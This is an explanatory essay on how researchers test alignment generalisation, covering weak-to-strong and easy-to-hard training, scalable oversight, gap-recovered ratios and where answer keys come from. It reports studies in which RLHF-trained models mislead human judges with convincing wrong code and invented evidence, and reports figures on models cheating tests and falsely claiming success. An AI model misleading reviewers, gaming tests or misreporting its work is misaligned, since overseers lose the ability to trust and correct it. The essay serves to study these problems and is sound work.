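# Testing alignment generalisation with questions whose answers are known

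## What do experiments on alignment generalisation test?

Alignment generalisation is the extent to which an AI system that does what people want on tasks they can check also does what they want on tasks they cannot. It matters because developers now give language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, work that the people overseeing them struggle to judge, such as long programs, scientific analyses and research on whether other AI systems are safe. Researchers have proposed several training methods for getting correct answers in such cases. They test a method by applying it to hard questions whose answers they know but withhold from the method, then comparing the results with those answers.

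Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and developers then train it further on human judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They give the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no human rater could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security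 Institute (AISI), describes the likely result as a model whose outputs score well with the reward model but fail under careful scrutiny.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score it receives in training. Training raises the score, and human approval rises too if the score imitates human judgement well. Correctness rises only to the extent that the judges can tell correct outputs from merely convincing ones.

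A reviewer might have ten minutes to approve or reject a computer program written by a language model, and might know the programming language but understand only parts of the program. Wen and colleagues set up an experiment closely resembling this situation. They recruited ten students with Python experience, who could write and run their own tests. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test checks that a program gives the right output for one particular input, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. In a pilot study, the reviewers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this limited testing during training by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

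The training raised reviewers' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Reviewers accepted 29.6 per cent of wrong programs before the training and 47.9 per cent after it. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. Some of those programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, although the model had never been shown those tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model was correct more often and its mistakes misled people far less. So the problem was the judgement that the reward imitated, rather than the training procedure.

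That experiment used a small model by present standards and few reviewers, with a rule standing in for their ratings. Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on its author's experience with AI systems and describes models that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite developers' published figures for impossible coding tasks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but the worry is that they will miss others.

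### Four approaches

Experiments can study alignment by counting correct answers if they use a definition from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. It is misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when somebody simply asks. A model that could give the right answer but gives a wrong one therefore has an alignment problem, even if the question is about arithmetic, and fixing it means changing how the model uses its knowledge.

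Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on easy questions, for which people can supply reliable labels, in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. A label is the answer to a training question, or a verdict on an answer. The model must already have the skill to answer the hard questions, so the easy examples only need to show it which task people want done. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy data often did nearly as well on hard test questions as models trained on hard data, though the benefit may start to decline when the gap between easy and hard is large enough.

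In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model is trained on labels from a weaker model, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are. Researchers hope the stronger model will become more accurate than its labels, but it could equally learn to copy the errors, because training rewards it for matching the labels. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found results between these two outcomes. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two. The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

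Unsupervised elicitation draws out what a model knows without using any correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the model labels a set of questions itself and a search procedure revises the labels to raise a score, $U = \alpha P - I$. $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other (such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without $I$, the search could score well by labelling every answer true. The model then trains on the final labels. The method relies on the desired concept already standing out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, the method did no better than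 guessing.

Scalable oversight improves supervision and does not, at first, address generalisation. It covers any procedure that helps people supervise models reliably even when the models are better than they are at the task. In debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a human judge decides. Because one side gains by exposing flaws, the judge may learn of a flaw they would never have found alone. Another procedure breaks a large question into parts small enough to check. Bowman and colleagues propose testing such procedures by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts check the result at the end. Bowkis and colleagues add that a reliable procedure of this kind could also reveal whether a model trained on easier tasks had generalised as its developers hoped.

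### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, and the difficulty of supervising them

Some tasks don't need this. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, so somebody can verify success and experts reliably agree on what is correct. The standard example is proving a theorem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes this case as exceptional, because with a sound proof checker, training can reward exactly what people want, a valid proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Drawing out the implications of a research paper is fuzzy. So is recognising a bus in a picture, since nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus.

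A second distinction is needed, between fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise and those that are hard to supervise. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is easy to supervise because almost anyone can do it, so people can supply thousands of good labels and ordinary training works. Judging what an experiment implies about the safety of an AI model is also fuzzy, but here human judgement is systematically flawed, which is what Bowkis and colleagues mean by hard to supervise. If a thousand people each make random errors, those errors largely cancel out, but a model trained on their labels learns the errors they share as if they were correct. Burns and colleagues similarly note that their weak models' mistakes depend on the question and are much harder to deal with than labels flipped at random.

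Experts share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists had time to correct the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not, because wrongly judging a system safe could lead a developer to release it before anyone finds the error.

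A crisp task can also be hard to supervise for a person with limited time or skill. Whether a program passes 34 unit tests is a crisp question, yet the student reviewers accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Experimenters depend on tasks like this because they can find out the right answer when the reviewer often cannot.

### The parts of an experiment

An experiment on any of the four approaches needs a model to test, a supervisor, training questions, hard test questions and an answer key. The supervisor is the person or model whose judgements train or steer the model under test. The answer key contains the correct answers to the test questions. The experimenter holds it, and the method does not use it.

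Suppose that the model's job is now to take over from the code reviewer and say whether a given program works. The reviewer is the supervisor, and the training questions are programs for the model to learn from. The hard test questions are new programs, many of them with faults that the reviewer tends to miss, and the answer key records which of these pass the full set of unit tests. In the experiment that Wen and colleagues ran, reviewers misjudged 45.7 per cent of the trained model's programs. That shortfall in accuracy, measured against the answer key, is the supervision gap. (The key has limits of its own: as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe, a program can pass every test supplied and still hide a bug on an input that nobody tried.)

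Each approach would use the reviewer differently:

- For easy-to-hard generalisation, the model trains only on short programs that the reviewer can check completely.
- For weak-to-strong generalisation, it trains on the reviewer's verdicts about programs of every length, wrong verdicts included.
- Unsupervised elicitation ignores the reviewer and looks for a set of verdicts that hang together by the model's own lights.
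- Under scalable oversight the reviewer gets help, perhaps from a second model that points to suspicious lines or suggests inputs to try, and the model trains on the improved verdicts.

The experimenter then scores all four against the same key.

Published experiments have the same basic structure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that has had no training on human judgements. They give easy-to-hard methods labelled easy questions, and unsupervised methods unlabelled hard questions. In one case the easy set consists of statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the hard task is to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. No method may use the correct labels for the hard training questions, or even the proportion of those labels that are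 "true". The researchers then score each method on a separate test set for which they have labels.

Keeping the known answers from the method being tested takes some care. Wen and colleagues' unsupervised method matched the results of training on true labels so closely that they suspected the labels had leaked. They copied the questions into a new file without the labels and ran the method again, and one of them reproduced the findings independently with different code.

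These experiments use questions that somebody was able to settle, although the methods they test are meant for questions that nobody can. Canavan and colleagues say that the labels they score against would be missing for real tasks beyond human ability, and Burns and colleagues use correct labels only "for scientific and evaluation purposes". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* lists as a limitation that its tests could cover only datasets that people had already labelled reliably. According to *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ordinary tests of AI ability also tend to leave out fuzzy tasks because they are so hard to grade.

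Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even in principle, nobody can directly measure how well training has generalised to a task if performance on that task can't be evaluated. They suggest using stand-ins whose answers are known, such as tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. A good score on a stand-in is evidence about the real questions only if they share whatever made the method succeed on the stand-in.

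## Why must the experimenter know the answers to the hard questions?

Experimenters need stand-in questions with known answers because the verdicts that developers already collect from supervisors for training can't reliably show whether the training method worked. A supervisor who is sometimes wrong will reject the model's correct answers to questions the supervisor gets wrong, and will approve every answer from a model that has learned to repeat the supervisor's opinions, including the wrong ones.

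### Approval can rank models backwards

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right. A model answers the same questions and gets 950 right, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. The questions then divide as follows.

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

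On a yes/no question, two wrong answers must match, so the model and the supervisor agree on the 665 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, or 680 in total. As a share, that is $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.68$. A second model that copies the supervisor perfectly agrees on all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If the supervisor approves whatever matches their own answer, the copy scores 100 per cent, while the first model, which gets 950 right, scores 68 per cent. The supervisor rejects 320 of the first model's answers, and 285 of those are correct.

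Approval isn't always this misleading. For a supervisor with accuracy $s$ and a model with accuracy $m$, whose errors are independent, the rate of agreement is

$$ms + (1-m)(1-s) = (1-s) + m(2s-1).$$

With $s = 0.7$ this comes to $0.3 + 0.4m$, which rises as the model improves. Approval would rank models correctly if their errors were all independent of the supervisor's. But training on a supervisor's judgements might make a model's errors resemble the supervisor's. Without independence, a model that agrees with this supervisor on 68 per cent of questions could have any accuracy from 38 per cent (if all 320 disagreements are on questions the supervisor gets right) to 98 per cent (if they include all 300 of the supervisor's mistakes).

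A model that is always right agrees with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, here 70 per cent of the time. If a model agrees more often than that, it shares some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used this comparison to look for copying in their weak-to-strong experiments. The strong models consistently agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy, so they had picked up some of the mistakes. This check requires knowing the supervisor's accuracy, which is calculated from the answer key.

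The accurate model does better than the copy only on the disagreement set, the 300 test questions on which the supervisor's answer differs from the key. The accurate model gets 285 of these right and the copy gets none. On the other 700 questions, the copy does better, with 700 right to the accurate model's 665. A supervisor can't pick out the 300, because anyone who could would have answered them correctly.

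The supervisor could examine a small sample of the questions more carefully. If this settles them, the experimenter now knows their answers and has a small answer key. Otherwise, the experimenter has only the supervisor's own second opinion.

### What human judges approve

The arithmetic assumes that the supervisor decides before seeing the model's answer. Real judges see the answer first, often with an argument for it, so a model might change their minds whether its answer is right or wrong. Wen and colleagues, who found that students approved faulty code in the programming half of their experiment, let the models argue in the other half.

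In that half, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection whose answer key is based on the votes of three to five people who had no time limit. The researchers hired 35 judges, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The judges could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, while the programming reviewers had ten minutes per program. In both halves the researchers sampled 250 questions, paid more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell the judges whether an output came from the model before or after training.

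They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. The other used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this task, given without a time limit. Correctness barely changed in all three set-ups.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
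|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more often than chance. Their comments help explain why. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and drifted into defending the other, or invented evidence that was plainly irrelevant. After training, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments were more consistent.

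Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The reading judges used their full three minutes both times, and the programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The change also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of judges, depending on the set-up. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the reading set-ups) because there were only ten reviewers.

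When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, they got more accurate models, but approval of those models rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, training had rewarded the right choice but had not improved the explanations, so the judges often marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving. Somebody choosing between the trained models by approval would probably have picked the less accurate one. The programming reviewers' verdicts also correlated more strongly with the results of the two easiest unit tests (0.59) than with whether the program worked (0.49).

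Giving judges only three minutes is an artificially poor standard of supervision, and the researchers did not test how the results change with more capable judges. They argue in defence that much of the human feedback behind real models comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. The time limit also made the judges less reliable than the people who produced the answer key, which let the researchers count the judges' mistakes.

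An automatic detector didn't remove the need for the answer key either. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model, it did little better than guessing, and they could tell only because they knew which programs were faulty.

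### Two ratios and their floors

With an answer key, an experimenter can report plain accuracy. But an accuracy of 76 per cent could be a triumph or a disappointment, depending on what the model could have achieved with good labels. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation therefore usually reports the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues define as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

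Here "student" means the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" means its accuracy after training on correct labels instead. PGR is 0 if the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. The perfect copy in the earlier example has a PGR of 0 whatever the ceiling is.

All three accuracies are measured by counting matches with the answer key, and the ceiling also requires correct labels for the training questions. The supervisor's labels can't replace the key, because the supervisor would match its own labels on every question and score 100 per cent, and no student could score higher.

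*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* uses a similar ratio for easy-to-hard generalisation, called the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy-trained} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard-trained} - \text{untrained}}.$$

The three terms are one model's accuracies on hard test questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training examples. (The "gap" in this name is the difference that hard labels make to the model's accuracy. Elsewhere, "supervision gap" means how far the supervisor falls short of the answer key.) Measuring every term again requires the answer key, and training on hard questions also requires their correct labels, which would be missing in the real case.

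The important difference between the ratios is the floor. PGR measures progress from the weak supervisor's score, SGR from what the strong model could do already. Suppose that the weak supervisor scores 60, the untrained strong model 70, the trained model 76 and the ceiling is 80. Then

$$\frac{76-60}{80-60} = 0.80 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{76-70}{80-70} = 0.60.$$

The trained model beats its supervisor by 16 points, but it was already 10 points ahead before any training. The paper on easy training data found that a large model with no training examples could greatly outperform a smaller one with them, so it used the untrained model's score as the floor.

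The effect can be much larger in real experiments. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained three sizes of the language model OLMo2 on multiple-choice answers supplied by the smallest of them, whose own accuracy was 43.1 per cent. The table below gives their published accuracies, averaged over five sets of questions, and their published figures for the share recovered, which use the untrained model as the floor. The last column is the share calculated from the same accuracies with the supervisor as the floor.

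| Student (parameters) | Untrained | Trained on weak labels | Ceiling | Recovered, untrained floor | Recovered, supervisor floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 91% | 91% |
| 7 billion | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 48% | 85% |
| 13 billion | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 12% | 83% |

Weak labels lose most of their value as the student grows if gains are measured from the untrained floor, but hardly any if gains are measured from the supervisor floor. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the largest model was already about 31 points more accurate than its supervisor before training, and the weak labels added only 0.9 of a point. The supervisor floor is suited to testing whether a strong model can end up better than its supervisor, while the untrained floor is suited to testing whether the training was worth doing, which seems to me the more useful question.

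Using the supervisor's score as the floor can even hide harm done by training. If the trained model in the worked example had scored 66 instead of 76, its PGR would be 0.30, which looks respectable, even though training had lowered its score by 4 points. Something similar happened in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, where the task was to find the best move in a puzzle. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model with no further training.

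Another weakness is that the untrained floor depends on how the experimenter asks the question, since an untrained model may know the answer but give it in the wrong format. In the chess experiments in *Trust Functions*, every untrained model scored 0.0 per cent under the evaluation procedure, so the ratio there is the trained model's accuracy divided by the ceiling. With a low floor of this kind, the ratio combines two improvements, learning the answer format and getting more answers right. To help separate them, Canavan and colleagues include a baseline in which they show the model example questions with randomly assigned labels, so that it sees the format but learns nothing reliable about the answers.

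When two methods are tested on the same model and the same questions, changing the floor changes how far apart their scores look but not which is higher, because both scores go through the same subtraction and division. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained only on the weak labels that a separate predictor had rated as trustworthy, which raised the 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy to 80.9 per cent. This method scores 96 per cent against 12 for ordinary weak labels with the untrained floor, and 99 against 83 with the supervisor floor.

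The ceiling is the result of one way of training on correct labels, and a model can exceed it, so the ratio can be greater than 1. The same filtering method took the smallest student to 50.5 per cent, above its ceiling of 49.6, a recovery of 114 per cent. Errors in the labels treated as correct can also lower a ceiling. Apart from the labels, the ceiling model should receive every advantage that the student receives. When Burns and colleagues gave their students extra practice at predicting the text of ChatGPT conversations, they gave the ceiling models the same practice. Otherwise, part of the gain from the practice would have looked like better generalisation from weak labels.

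### When the gap is small

When the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small, dividing by it magnifies every measurement error. Suppose a method scores 78 and the floor is 76. The share recovered is 2/3, or 0.67, if the ceiling is 79, but it falls to 0.50 if the ceiling is 80 and to 0.40 if the ceiling is 81.

A test could easily misplace the ceiling by a point. For a model whose true accuracy is 80 per cent, the standard error on 1,000 questions is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, and the floor and the result carry similar errors. Write $f$ for the floor, $t$ for the trained model's score, $c$ for the ceiling and $R$ for the ratio. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

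$$\frac{1}{c-f}\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + R^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-R)^2\sigma_f^2}.$$

With a floor of 76, a result of 78 and a ceiling of 80, the ratio is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.4, so it shows very little. With a floor of 40, a result of 60 and a ceiling of 80, the ratio is again 0.5, but its standard error is only about 0.05. In practice, all three models usually answer the same test questions, so some of the random error cancels out and the standard errors are smaller than these. Variation between training runs increases them.

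The simplest remedy is to choose models with a wide gap between them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give a substantial gap as one reason for pairing a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a significance test that compares the filtered student and the ceiling model question by question. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their 22 language datasets, which a few extreme ratios barely affect.

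A ratio on its own is therefore not enough to judge a method. Experimenters should also report the raw accuracies of the weak supervisor, the untrained model, the trained model and the ceiling, so that readers can work out the ratio with either floor. They should give the number of test questions and training runs, an error range for the ratio, and the prompt they used for the untrained model. If the ratio is an average over several datasets, they should report the result for each one, because a single dataset with a tiny gap can dominate the mean.

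### Keeping the answers out of training

To keep the answer key from spoiling the experiment, researchers use it only for scoring and give the method no labels that it would lack in real use. Canavan and colleagues also bar their methods from using any information about which training questions have an objective answer, or about misleading features that the researchers have planted in the data. Burns and colleagues were less strict about the proportion of true answers. They balanced most of their datasets so that half the labels were "true", and their most successful method on language tasks, which encourages the student to trust its own confident answers, assumed that half of each batch was true. They report that this assumption usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. Somebody looking for rare security flaws in a large body of code would not know in advance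 what proportion of the answers were true.

Withholding the labels puts the model in the same position as one trained on questions nobody can answer. However, the experimenter still has the answers and can use them to choose settings, which a developer without the answers could not do. Every method has such settings, including how long to train, which part of the network to read and which of several random starting points to keep.

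Choosing when to stop training shows how much this can matter. A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's errors, so the best result comes from stopping at the right moment. Burns and colleagues tested picking that moment by checking against the correct labels, which they call cheating and do not count as a valid method. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels, which a developer without the correct labels could do, raised it by only about 5.

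Methods that use no labels can also depend on the answer key for their settings. Several of those that Canavan and colleagues tested are probes, simple formulas that compute a truth score from a model's internal activity. One type learns a direction in that activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. This procedure doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Following earlier work, the researchers chose the end that gave the better measured performance. They used the layer of the network where this type of probe did best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems. Choosing an end takes only one bit of information, but a probe with the wrong end chosen will classify most true statements as false. A developer with a weak supervisor could choose the end that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels, which should work if the supervisor is right more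 often than not.

Choosing settings with the answer key can inflate a result in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is luck. Suppose that 20 versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 76 per cent, and that the experimenter tests each on 1,000 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 78.5 per cent. With an untrained floor of 70 and a ceiling of 80, the share of the gap recovered rises from 0.60 to 0.85, even though no version is truly more accurate than the others. A new set of test questions would expose this, because the winner would score around 76 on them.

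In the second case the chosen version really is better. A student whose training is stopped at the ideal moment will also be more accurate on new questions, so a new test set will not reveal any problem. The experiment is unrealistic because nobody could find that moment without the answer key. The remedy is to restrict how the experimenter chooses, for instance by using only the weak labels, or by making every choice on other tasks and not changing it afterwards. Burns and colleagues did some of this. They checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

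Automated research makes the problem worse, because a program can try far more settings than a person. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 devised and tested weak-to-strong methods themselves. The researchers removed every label from the agents' workspace, but the agents could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between versions of a method. They recommend testing any method found this way on entirely separate datasets.

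Even an experimenter who never tunes a setting needs the answer key to identify and drop a method that fails. In real use, the failing method's answers would look like any others. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. They warn that, without correct labels for those cases, the method's inadequacy might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically.

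## Where do reliable answers to hard questions come from?

An answer key can come from experts, a program that checks answers, information the experimenter withholds from the supervisor, deliberately planted errors, or later events that settle the question. Each source suits different tasks and is prone to different mistakes. The kind of mistake matters as well as the number, because a key that shares the supervisor's errors will reward a model for copying them.

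### Experts

When a program can't mark the answers, an experimenter usually has to rely on specialists. This is expensive, since specialists have to write each question and others have to check it, and it works only on subjects where specialists are usually right.

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of questions written so that experts can answer them but other skilled people can't. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent on average. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled non-experts got 34 per cent, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an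 hour per question on average.

An experimenter could therefore ask a non-expert to supervise a model on these questions and use the answer key to find the supervisor's mistakes. But the key may also contain mistakes. On 35 per cent of the answers, an expert in the field disagreed with the question's writer, so either one of them was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset, keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring experts to agree with the answer key is very good at removing isolated mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, an expert picks the same wrong option on one in ten of those, and experts get 75 per cent of the other questions right. If two experts answer independently and both must match the key, the key is wrong on only about 0.2 per cent of the questions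 that remain. But if the mistakes are common in the field, so that an expert makes the same one half the time, the key is still wrong on 4.7 per cent.

GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on the Diamond questions when GPQA came out. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking of models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3 per cent. (The page also shows 65 per cent for experts and 34 per cent for non-experts, but those figures are for the full set of 448 questions.) Another evaluator, Vals AI, no longer runs the test on new models because scores have stopped rising (*GPQA Diamond*). The questions are still hard for a non-expert supervisor, but a model that already answers 96 per cent correctly has little room to improve with training, so the floor and the ceiling would be too close together to measure much.

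Experts can also mark work that has no short answer, and sometimes they already do so for other reasons. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. The essay suggests doing the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests. Researchers would not have to invent a marking scheme, but the grades would be only as good as the profession's usual standards of judgement.

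### Programs that check answers

Once someone has written a program to check answers, marking another answer takes almost no extra work. But the task has to be precisely defined, and the program's check may not quite match the question.

In SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, models try to fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before the original fix. A program then runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others check that nothing else has broken. The projects' own programmers had already written the tests, so the answer key took little extra work to make.

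But those programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another case, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The problem description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the fault described and still fail. Tests can also be too weak and accept an incomplete fix.

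In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the author's. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, works this way, and its answers are often large integers or complicated expressions. The comparison is reliable, but the author's answer may be wrong. A formal proof avoids this problem because a program can verify every step, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. Somebody still has to translate the question into formal language, and a valid proof of a badly translated question would pass. Few questions outside mathematics and software can be translated this way.

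For some unsolved problems, a program can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems of this type. They come closer than most test questions to work beyond human ability. The program can mark a model's answers, but experimenters have no correct answers to train a ceiling model on, so they can't calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

### Hidden information and planted errors

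An experimenter can also make an easy question hard by withholding information from the judge, for instance by asking about a story that only the experimenter and the model have read. The answer key is easy to produce and usually reliable, because anyone with the text can find the answer. This works only for questions that a document can settle.

Another way to get a reliable answer is to plant an error, since whoever planted it knows where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used planted bugs to test critics, which are language models that point out faults in another model's work. They paid contractors to edit a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written and describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three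 attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The contractors' descriptions of the planted bugs served as the answer key. Other contractors rating a critique could check whether it mentioned the described bug, and they agreed with one another about this much more than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Asking the raters to find every important fault themselves would have been slow and unreliable. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to write a critique, and they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did.

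A program with a planted bug may also contain other bugs. If a critic reports a different problem, it may have invented the problem or found a real one that nobody knew about, and the answer key can't be used to tell which. So the key can be used to measure how many known faults a critic misses, but people have to judge how many of its other complaints are false alarms. Planting errors also works best when a small change clearly spoils a piece of work. A contractor can break a program by editing one line, but it is harder to ruin a good research plan with a single error.

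McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones, taken from ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had marked down for a clear fault. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers had collected only those that a person had already noticed. Neither set includes natural bugs that no reviewer noticed, although those most need a better method of supervision.

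The choice of answer key made a large difference to the results. Contractors preferred critiques from the trained critic, CriticGPT, to human critiques more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs, but 63 per cent of the time on natural bugs. Most of the critic's training data contained planted bugs, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

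The researchers also tried using software tests as the answer key. They ran ChatGPT on difficult competition problems many times, until they had both a passing and a failing solution to each problem. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Critiques from a model gave them no significant help. That critic was an early version which produced only one critique per solution, and the researchers suspect that the bugs were too difficult for it. Still, testing critics only on planted bugs would have made them look much more helpful.

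Planted errors may also share features that reveal they were planted. To check, the researchers trained other models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, so the edits were not trivially detectable. But the risk is real. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that worked on deliberately faulty code failed on their own model's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues suggest having models plant the bugs in future, which might make the bugs more like models' own mistakes.

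### Two proposals for fuzzy tasks

Software tests and planted bugs don't cover the fuzzy research judgements that people most want to supervise better. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose two substitutes for these judgements, both with known answers.

The first approach is to use tasks that an expert in the subject can judge easily but a non-expert can't. An experimenter might ask non-experts whether the design of a biology experiment supports its conclusion, help some of them with a scalable oversight procedure, and compare all their verdicts with biologists' verdicts. This applies sandwiching to fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues particularly want tests in which the pieces of evidence depend on one another, because they think existing procedures handle such evidence badly.

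Expert answers can serve as the known answers only if the experts are right. Experimenters can ask several experts separately and drop the questions on which they disagree, but this removes many of the fuzziest questions and keeps any mistake the experts share. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have marked a model wrong for denying that the aether existed.

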